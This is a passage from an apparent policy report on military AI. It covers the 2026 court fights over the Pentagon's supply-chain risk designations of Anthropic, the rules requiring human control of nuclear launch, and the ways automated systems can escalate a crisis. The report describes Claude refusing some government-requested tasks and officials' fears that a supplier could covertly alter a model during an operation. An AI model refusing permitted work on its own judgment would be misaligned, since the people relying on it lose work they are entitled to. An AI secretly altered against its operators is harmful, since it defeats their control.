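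The right to refuse also gives a company more power when there are few sellers. OpenAI says several labs generally share its red lines. If every lab that can build a frontier model refused the same use, they would have set national policy without a vote, whether or not the policy was wise. Anthropic's strongest argument is that its product doesn't work well enough for a task, because a supplier should say so and the Pentagon can test the claim. Its surveillance argument is partly a claim about what American law should be, and the company has no more authority on that question than any citizen.

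That is the best reason for Congress to settle the matter. A statute would bind every supplier and every future secretary, and voters can remove the members who passed it. The Congressional Research Service updated its *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) in April. The dispute also helped inspire the Senate's proposed rules on autonomous weapons and domestic monitoring, which address both of Anthropic's concerns.

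A statute would not settle every dispute, because Congress could allow a use that a lab considers unsafe, and the lab might still decline to sell its model for it. Until Congress passes a law, the decision falls to officials, who can change suppliers, and to companies, which can turn down the work. The view that Congress should decide gives them no guidance in the meantime, when they may have to act quickly, as in February 2026, when Anthropic had three days to answer the Pentagon.

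## The court rulings on the Anthropic designations

Anthropic won in one federal court and lost in another. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one of the Pentagon's two supply chain risk designations and stopped agencies from carrying out President Trump's ban on Claude. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1. Civilian agencies may therefore use Claude again, but the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic from military contracts and subcontracts. Neither court suggested that the Pentagon had to keep buying Claude.

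### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth made the designations under two laws, which send legal challenges to different courts. A company can contest a designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in an ordinary trial court. Only the D.C. Circuit can review one under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and the company must file within 60 days. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. The judges had little precedent. Lawfare knew of only one publicly reported use of either law, in September 2025.

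| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what effect | Spying on the system, or denying, disrupting or degrading its function | Spying, or denying, disrupting or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" the product's function |
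| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Main safeguard | The secretary explains to congressional committees which milder measures he considered | The company gets notice and a chance to reply first, unless national security is urgently at stake |

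Congress wrote § 3252 in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains would let malicious code into military networks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Section 4713 comes from a 2018 law with a broader definition, and the second case depended largely on its use of the word "manipulate".

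### The orders in the spring

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the § 3252 designation and both public bans until she could decide the case. She called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers.

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the § 4713 designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, as Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)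 lists Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, among the three judges who issued the order.

The designation therefore still barred contractors from using Claude on defense contracts, MeriTalk noted, even though Anthropic had won its first hearing in California.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin decided the case by summary judgment, which allows a judge to rule without a trial when nobody disputes the important facts. She judged the designation mainly on the administrative record, the papers officials had in front of them when they acted. This lets a judge check whether officials had a real reason at the time or their lawyers supplied one later.

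She found the record "slim". Emil Michael's four-page memo contained the Pentagon's entire reasoning, and he wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He made a similar claim in a March 17 court declaration, but his next one, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left the argument that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

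A company that alleges retaliation for its speech must show that the Constitution protected the speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

Lin found the motive in the officials' own words. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". The government replied that it would have treated a company that refused in silence the same way. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had kept its restrictions for two years without being called a risk. She added that no contract could remove the government's fear of secret changes to Claude, so it was hard to argue that the refusal alone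 had caused the designation.

The timeline supports the government more than Lin allowed. Hegseth issued his ultimatum two days before Amodei's public refusal, and made the designation depend on whether Anthropic refused. Anthropic would probably have avoided the designation by signing. Lin answered that the dispute was already public by then, because Amodei had published an essay in January and given a newspaper interview on February 12. The officials were probably motivated by both the refusal and the publicity, and the legal question is whether the refusal would have been enough without the publicity.

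Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or customer. Lin found that the bans failed even this easier test, because they covered agencies with no security role and contractors' purely private business. When she asked at the hearing whether the government could lawfully end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer was "reticent" to answer yes or no.

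**Due process.** The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a hearing before it takes away a legal right, except in an emergency. Damage to a reputation doesn't trigger this requirement by itself, but Lin ruled that the damage to Anthropic's reputation and its loss of the right to compete for federal work together did. Advance notice would have let Anthropic tell Michael that it had no remote access to Claude once the Pentagon was running it.

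Lin held that the statute, § 3252, applies to covert acts and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary". She said she would have reached this result even with maximum deference to the Pentagon. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He wrote that milder measures were unavailable but named none, and he sent congressional committees six identical letters that left out the discussion Congress had asked for. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the intelligence undersecretary, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

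Congress apparently never asked for the missing discussion. Legislators had arranged for routine monitoring, which Feaver calls a police patrol, but then did not read its report. Lin enforced Congress's rule only because a company with billions of dollars at stake had sued.

Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. Hegseth's lawyers had admitted that this order had no legal basis but would not agree to have the court block it. She also barred the agencies that had taken part from carrying out Trump's ban. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had no power to order agencies to stop using its products. A president may therefore still be able to tell agencies which AI to avoid, as long as the order isn't retaliation. Lin repeated that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

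### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They asked whether the Pentagon had enough support for its conclusion, which is an easier standard to meet than whether the conclusion was right. Their main argument has four steps:

1. Anthropic builds limits into Claude, and these have stopped it from doing some tasks that government users requested.
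2. Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about permitted uses, and an executive had reportedly questioned Claude's role in the Maduro raid.
3. The Pentagon will need newer versions of Claude, and Anthropic trains them.
4. The Pentagon therefore could not be sure that Claude would perform as intended in a future operation.

For the first step, the majority used Anthropic's descriptions of its training. The company teaches Claude to follow a written constitution and respect "values such as individual privacy and political freedom". A model with those values might refuse a surveillance task that nobody had specifically blocked. Using the company's descriptions this way gives other labs a reason to reveal less about how they train their models.

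The majority then had to show that the risk fell under § 4713. They did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that a person can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They reasoned that by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, Anthropic shapes the product to deny some of its functions.

The judges also accepted Hegseth's "clean break". A milder measure might have let contractors keep Claude for low-risk work, but the Pentagon would have had to examine every possible use by every major contractor. The judges thought Hegseth could reasonably avoid that delay and expense.

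According to Bot Mutiny, the majority concluded that the lack of advance notice did not matter because Anthropic's later challenge failed, so an earlier one would not have helped. The Pentagon had sent the company its supporting papers on March 19, the company responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. The majority's reasoning is weak, because Hegseth had already announced in February that his decision was "final". Lin had faced similar facts and declined to assume that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing.

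The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. But they ruled that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it rejected an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

At the May hearing, Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, had already condemned the Pentagon's actions, as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate", read alongside the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, and does not include "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that the Pentagon could use the same label to threaten Anthropic's replacement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her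 as saying that Anthropic did fit the definition, but the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes show that she thought it did not.

The wording gives each side some support. It helps Katsas that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs and, in 2018, wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". But nearly all software is designed not to do certain things. If designing it that way is manipulation, a company that builds a phone to resist wiretaps could be a supply chain risk. The remaining limit would be the finding that exclusion is "necessary", and the majority deferred to the secretary on that finding. Henderson's reading seems more plausible for a law about supply chain security.

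Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words describe different threats.

### Where the rulings conflict

The two courts applied different definitions, so Anthropic can be a risk under one law and not under the other. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252. Lin also ruled on Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order about contractors' private business, where the government's wish to punish Anthropic is easiest to see. The government could have removed Claude from the Treasury to punish Anthropic and from military software as a precaution.

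The rulings are much harder to reconcile on the Pentagon's own decision. Hegseth made both designations at the same time and based both mainly on Michael's memo. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a decisive motive, whereas Katsas found that the cause was Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

Lin and Katsas also disagreed about urgency. Lin saw no emergency, partly because the Pentagon controls when it installs a new version of Claude. Katsas accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly and could hear from the company afterwards. The six-month phase-out fits Lin's view somewhat better, since the military kept using Claude in a war after calling it an unacceptable risk. But commanders may have had no replacement ready.

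Another D.C. Circuit decision makes the urgency ruling more vulnerable. On August 18, the court held in *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense* that the Pentagon should have notified a company before labeling it a "Chinese military company". Lin relied heavily on that case. But the court found only procedural errors and left the label in place while the Pentagon corrected them, so a win for Anthropic on notice alone might not end its exclusion.

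Much of the disagreement is about what judges should do when nobody can be sure how a model will behave. Lin wanted some evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its product. Katsas thought the uncertainty itself could justify the secretary's decision. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, he said in May that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

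Suppose a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000, and a headquarters makes 5,000 requests during an operation. If refusals are independent, there is a 39 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.9999^5,000). A commander has good reason to worry about that. But the same arithmetic applies to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so unpredictability can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. The argument for excluding it has to rest mostly on Anthropic's refusal to accept the "all lawful uses" term.

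### Arguments from outside the case

Outside groups filed 15 friend-of-the-court briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and one for the Pentagon. Some of Anthropic's supporters had run the institutions that the court was deferring to. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers backed the company in March, and former secretaries filed again in April. Former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta and a group of former national security officials also supported the company. The case for deference rests on the government's expertise, and many people with that expertise disagreed with the secretary.

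In a brief that Lin's order quotes, trade associations for government contractors described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some of their members had built Claude into products for the government and did not know which rules now applied to them. They feared that the Pentagon could treat any of them as it had treated Anthropic, without findings or a hearing. This is a strong objection to how the government acted, even for someone who thinks the Pentagon was right to drop Claude, because companies that could adapt to a strict rule can't plan for a penalty announced on social media.

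In another brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage people who understand the technology from discussing its dangers. If they are right, the Pentagon could lose useful information, because suppliers would have a reason to keep quiet about what their models do badly.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, made the case for the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agrees with Lin that officials can't end judicial review by invoking national security, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objects that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop using Claude, and perhaps to keep contractors from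 building it into weapons, but it does not explain why the Treasury had to drop Claude too.

Conservatives disagreed among themselves. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, supports Lin's ruling and criticizes officials who make flimsy security allegations and then attack a company online.

### Rehearing and appeals

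On October 13, Anthropic petitioned all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc. They had not decided by November 20. Morse supports the prediction that they will agree by citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court rehears very few decisions, but the split panel and the tension with *Hesai* make this case a better candidate than most.

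If the judges agree to rehear the case, they would ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment. The Pentagon's exclusion has been in effect since March, so it would stay in force unless they also paused it. Anthropic could also go to the Supreme Court.

The California case falls under a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, where the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction on April 2. Both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it was still on hold on August 27, when Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction. She refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. A permanent injunction normally makes an appeal against the preliminary one moot, so the government would have to challenge her final judgment instead. Bot Mutiny cites a *WIRED* report that both rulings could face years of appeals.

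### What judges can check

Judges can check whether an official had legal authority, followed the required steps and gave a reason that the record supports. They can also look for an illegal motive. In these cases, their review ended a government-wide ban and a boycott by military contractors, and it made Michael's memo public.

Most decisions about adopting military AI never reach a judge. The Pentagon does not need a court's approval to choose a model, write "any lawful use" into its contracts, or decide how carefully an analyst checks a target. A court can rule only if someone with a legal injury sues. When a lab accepts the Pentagon's terms, neither side has a reason to sue, and a citizen who dislikes those terms will rarely have the right to. The courts therefore heard Anthropic's case because it refused the terms, but they are unlikely to review the contracts that replaced Anthropic's.

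Courts also move more slowly than the Pentagon can change suppliers. Lin issued her final ruling exactly six months after Trump's post, and by then the Pentagon had replaced Claude in nearly all of its classified systems. She had no power to make the Pentagon a customer again.

A future secretary could avoid many of the mistakes that Lin found. He could say nothing online, ask the intelligence undersecretary for the assessment, list the milder measures he had rejected and leave civilian agencies alone. A judge would then have far less evidence of retaliation, even if the motive were the same. Under § 4713, as the D.C. Circuit now reads it, the secretary might not need to show that the supplier was hostile.

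A supplier that refuses the Pentagon's terms can always lose the contract. If Lin's ruling survives, the government can't also punish the company across its other business for criticizing officials. But if the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, the refusal can help justify keeping the company's products out of all Pentagon work, including work for other contractors. The First Amendment more clearly protects a company that argues in public than one that refuses quietly, because the quiet company has less speech to protect. A lab that never sells to the military probably has the least to fear, because the majority's reasoning depended on Claude already being part of the Pentagon's systems, though a contractor might still build that lab's model into a military product.

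## The rule that a human must decide on nuclear launch

The most visible limit that American elected leaders have themselves set on military AI concerns nuclear launch. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress adopted a similar policy the next month. The limit covers the launch decision much better than the steps before it, where software can shape what a president believes is happening.

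### From a Pentagon review to a vote in Congress

The Pentagon wrote the first version of this rule in the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy. The department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in making a similar promise that year.

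Because of the word "informing," this promise covers warning and advice as well as the launch. But a person in the loop can still rely heavily on software, as Maven's users do when they accept its detections one after another.

In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three representatives, including Don Beyer, introduced a bill to ban spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

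Diplomats made more progress. When Biden met Xi in November 2023, Breaking Defense (2023) reported signs that China was open to renouncing AI command of nuclear weapons. According to RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school, an American official publicly urged China the following May to match the 2022 promise. In September a Seoul summit on military AI adopted a non-binding declaration calling for human control over "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Fortune (2024) reported that China took part but did not sign.

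Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted narrower wording. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes the White House statement that both leaders affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary repeated the point, according to a report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, so both governments put it in writing.

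Congress followed in December with a policy statement in the NDAA for fiscal 2025. Under that policy, the use of AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. The statement sets out what Congress wants from the Pentagon, but there is no penalty for ignoring it.

| Date | Text | What it covers | Force |
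|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Policy that a president can change |
| November 2024 | Biden-Xi statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| December 2024 | NDAA for fiscal 2025 | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to execute an order | Policy statement in law |
| June 2026 | Senate committee's NDAA for fiscal 2027 | AI deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Ban, if it becomes law |

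The later texts mostly have more legal force but cover fewer steps. Only Biden's 2024 framework for AI in national security repeated the promise about "informing" the president, and Trump presumably canceled that framework with NSPM-11.

The launch ban in the Senate text is part of the same unfinished bill as the rules on autonomous weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, also has a bill on AI in nuclear targeting, which is the choice of what each weapon would hit. Military planners do most targeting long before a crisis, so even under a ban on launch decisions by AI, a president could be choosing among targets that software had selected years earlier.

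### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on the subject, in which Xi is reported as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military or nuclear uses and attributes no remark about AI to Trump.

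Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

The claim of a military agreement comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways in that interview. Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI. He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being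 involved".

These would be very different agreements. The first would rule out automatic fire by a ship's Phalanx gun. The third could allow a general to approve a campaign in the morning and let software choose targets for the rest of the day. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would count as a major military action by any definition.

China's published account does not mention the military agreement that Bessent described. Trump and Xi may well have agreed on something like it when they met, and Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with it. But an official who wanted to hold China to a limit on military AI could cite only that general sentence from its account. Neither side has explained how such an agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

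The two governments put agreements in writing when they want to. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, China published a numbered list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December and could spell out the military agreement then. Until they do, the 2024 sentence from Lima is the clearest commitment the two countries have made to each other about AI and nuclear weapons.

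### From warning to launch

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that. If the president wanted to respond before the missiles landed, everyone involved would have to complete five steps in that time:

1. **Sensing.** Satellites detect the heat of a launch within about a minute. Ground radars pick up the missiles several minutes later.
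2. **Assessment.** Warning officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, judge whether the attack is real and how large it is.
3. **Advice.** The head of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, and other advisers brief the president on a secure call and go through prepared options.
4. **Order.** The president chooses an option and proves his identity with a code. Nobody else has to agree.
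5. **Execution.** A command center sends a short coded message. Crews check it against codes they hold and launch the weapons.

| Step | What AI could do | Under the 2022 promise | Under a ban on AI launch decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Distinguish missiles from other sources of heat | Allowed with a person in the loop | Open to AI |
| Assessment | Estimate the chance that an attack is real | Allowed with a person in the loop | Open to AI |
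| Advice | Rank options and predict the enemy's reply | Allowed with a person in the loop | Open to AI |
| Order | Decide to launch | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Execution | Route messages and update targets | Allowed with a person in the loop | Open, unless AI makes the decision to launch or detonate |

A ban on letting AI decide to launch still allows AI to assess whether an attack is under way, and that assessment could mislead the person who decides. Suppose warning software examines 1,000 harmless events a year, such as space launches and large fires, and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack, which means a false alarm about once every ten years. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year and that the software would detect 99 percent of real attacks. When it reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1 percent. A president who had heard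 that the software was 99.99 percent accurate on harmless events could easily believe that the attack was almost certainly real.

A second kind of sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If a radar confirmed one in 1,000 of the false alarms and 99 percent of the real attacks, an alarm from both would have about a 91 percent chance of being real. But if one AI model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, the same flaw could produce both warnings, and the second would add much less evidence of an attack. Rules about who decides on a launch would not forbid an engineer from merging the two systems to save time.

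American nuclear commanders already use AI for some of their work. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the head of Strategic Command in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped interpret "vast data streams". The command also has non-nuclear work, and the quotation does not show which of the five steps, if any, uses AI. Kimball worries that the speed AI makes possible could weaken human oversight of both the plans behind a nuclear decision and the decision itself.

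Current policy may also increase demand for AI at the advice step. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as wanting "rationally employable, limited options" for nuclear use. A president with more options has more to compare in the same few minutes, so software that shortlists three of them would be very useful. It would also strongly influence the choice, much as the Air Force did in 1962 when it told Kennedy that the missiles in Cuba were mobile.

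AI outside the launch process could also cause a crisis. In September, American and Chinese security experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government could have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A person would still make that decision, so the rule on human control would not prevent such a crisis.

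### Eisenhower's letters to his commanders

For decades, U.S. officials told the public about a similar rule, that only the president could order the use of nuclear weapons. But President Eisenhower had secretly authorized some commanders to use them in an emergency, a practice called predelegation. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published the main documents after they were declassified in the 1990s and 2000s.

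A surprise attack might kill the president or cut his communications, and an enemy who expected this to stop retaliation would have more reason to strike. This problem makes automatic launch tempting, and Eisenhower tried to solve it in the late 1950s by approving instructions that let senior commanders use nuclear weapons if there was no time to reach him. He worried about having the instructions on paper and about someone further down the chain of command doing something foolish.

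In January 1961, ten days after President Kennedy took office, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate commander who faced a major Soviet action and could not reach the president "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

Control in the field appears to have been even looser than the letters allowed. Daniel Ellsberg, who visited Pacific bases as a military analyst around 1960, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the regional commander had passed his emergency authority down to other officers. Ellsberg also met a major at an air base in South Korea who thought he might launch his nuclear-armed planes without orders if he believed the base was in danger and had lost contact with his superiors. Communications with the region often failed, so this could realistically have happened. Ellsberg published this account from memory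 more than 50 years later. The declassified papers support what he wrote about the presidents' instructions more than what he wrote about junior officers' beliefs.

Another failure took longer to correct. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers told him that the standing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack killed the president or left him unreachable. This applied even if the attack was non-nuclear or came from only one of the two countries. Johnson approved changes that limited the response. In his 1964 campaign, he had attacked Barry Goldwater for being willing to give commanders more control over nuclear weapons.

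Peter Feaver's history *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) describes how leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order and never to go off otherwise, though measures that help with one aim often hurt the other. Predelegation made retaliation more certain but also made unauthorized use more likely. Civilians later pushed for electronic locks that needed a code, but even those depended on the people who ran them. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote that the Air Force had kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years, which the Air Force denies.

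This history shows a gap in the modern rule, because the Lima statement requires *human* control but does not specify whose. If a future president secretly allowed a general to launch whenever warning software reported an attack and communications were down, a human would still make the decision. But the general might have only the software's report to go on, and the public would probably not find out for decades. The American texts of 2022 and 2024 are better on this point because they refer to decisions by the president, but predelegation like Eisenhower's could still fit that wording, since the president decided to predelegate.

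### Why leaders drew a line here

Public opinion can be only part of the reason for the rule. People care about nuclear war, and politicians gain from opposing machines that could start one. But Jungherr and colleagues found that the public also dislikes fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon may still field them.

A launch order is also easier to define than most military decisions, because one person gives it at one moment and everyone involved knows what it means. Decisions about conventional targets are spread across analysts, commanders and software settings, as in Maven and Lavender, so it is much harder to write a rule that separates advice from control. Even with nuclear weapons, that distinction is clear only for the order itself. It is as unclear for nuclear warning and advice as for any other decision-support system, and most of the later commitments don't cover them.

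The rule's small effect on military capability probably explains more. A drone that needs a person's approval to strike can't do so once jamming cuts its link, whereas the American nuclear system was built around a president's order and loses little by keeping it. The rule also protects the authority of the leaders who made it. Launching nuclear weapons is one of the few uses of force that a president decides personally, so giving that decision to a machine would reduce his own power, not just that of officers far below him, as automating a targeting cell does.

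This fits Krasner's view that presidents control the issues they pay attention to. It also suggests they will protect their own decisions from AI sooner than the information those decisions depend on.

### The objection that the promise was cheap

The leaders may have given up little. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Lima agreement did not come from concern that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. Perry World House says governments have found machine launch "relatively easy to disavow" but still have not formally committed to renouncing it. Thorbecke calls Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation between the two countries.

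Only a minority have proposed automating nuclear launch, but the idea had some military logic. In the early 1980s, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system for retaliating if an attack wiped out the leadership. They built a partly automatic one called Perimeter, in which officers in a bunker would make the final decision, according to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009). In 2019 two American specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an AI-based response system because faster missiles were leaving the president less time to respond. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, publicly opposed using AI for nuclear command and control.

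A promise that is easy to make can also become valuable later. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit when neither superpower badly wanted them there, which made agreement easier than it would have been after they had built them. If warning times shrink or AI becomes better than people at judging attacks, some officers will want to automate more of the response. A president who refused could point to an existing rule.

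A promise that a human will decide on nuclear launch gives the other side limited reassurance if it cannot be verified. Governments can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images cannot show whether a person or a model approves a launch. Each government would have to rely on the other's word, intelligence about its procedures, or inspections of software that both keep secret.

The objection applies most strongly to the claim that the launch ban shows elected leaders control nuclear AI. The military gives up little under the ban, which still allows AI in the steps where it is most useful. A rule that required separate software for satellite and radar warnings, or independent tests of any model that ranks options for the president, would cost money and take time. It would also have to overcome the Pentagon's preference for speed. Perry World House argues that there is still time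 to agree on such measures, because armed forces adopt new technology much more slowly than companies develop it.

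## Experiments and accidents that bear on escalation

Military AI could help start or widen a war that no leader wants. The risk depends less on who approves buying a system than on who chooses its default settings, decides what testers must look for and tells crews when they may fire. The best evidence comes from 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet during the invasion of Iraq. Recent experiments with language models and with military cadets provide more evidence, but none reproduces a real crisis.

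### How a crisis can escalate by mistake

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the RAND research institute, distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation. Inadvertent escalation happens when leaders act deliberately but don't realize how serious the act will look to the other side. For example, an air force might bomb a radar to protect its pilots without knowing that the enemy also uses it to watch for a nuclear attack. Accidental escalation comes from an act that no leader ordered, such as a crew firing at the wrong aircraft.

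The most familiar worry about AI is that it will leave people too little time to decide. If a ship detects an aircraft 60 kilometers away, approaching at 900 kilometers an hour, the crew have four minutes before it arrives. Software that identifies the aircraft in five seconds instead of a minute gives them almost a minute more to radio the pilot or ask a nearby ship. But a commander could instead demand a faster decision, perhaps because the enemy's missiles have become faster too. The commander's procedures, rather than the software, determine which happens.

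Automated systems can also react to each other in ways their designers did not foresee. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price a textbook about flies. One program set its price slightly below the other's, while the second set its price 27 percent above the first's. Either rule would have been harmless alone, but together they pushed the price above $23 million before anyone noticed. Military alert systems could create a similar loop if each responded to the other's moves with slightly stronger ones, and testers would struggle to find it because they don't have the enemy's software. In a RAND wargame with human players, published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, though this was a single game.

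An enemy may also mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians. The United States called it a mistake, but many Iranian leaders believed it was deliberate. Iran did not escalate, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq, possibly in part because its leaders thought the United States was joining the war against them. A more confident government might have retaliated.

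Speed can also push decisions down to operators. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defense crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. An Iranian commander said the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, warns that AI could spread this kind of authority more widely. She imagines two allied teams that receive the same data but use different default settings, so one fires on the software's recommendation while the other waits for a person to review it. NATO officials have acknowledged that member states already apply different confidence thresholds. The enemy would have no way of knowing that a default setting, rather than an order, had led to the shot.

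Different officials control each of these risks:

| Risk | Decision that affects it | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | How long a crew has to confirm or cancel | Program office and commander |
| Interacting systems | Whether tests include an opponent's automated response | The services and the operational testing office |
| Misread signals | How quickly a government explains an accident | The president and diplomats |
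| Authority at low levels | When a crew may fire without asking | Combatant commander, within the secretary's rules |

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

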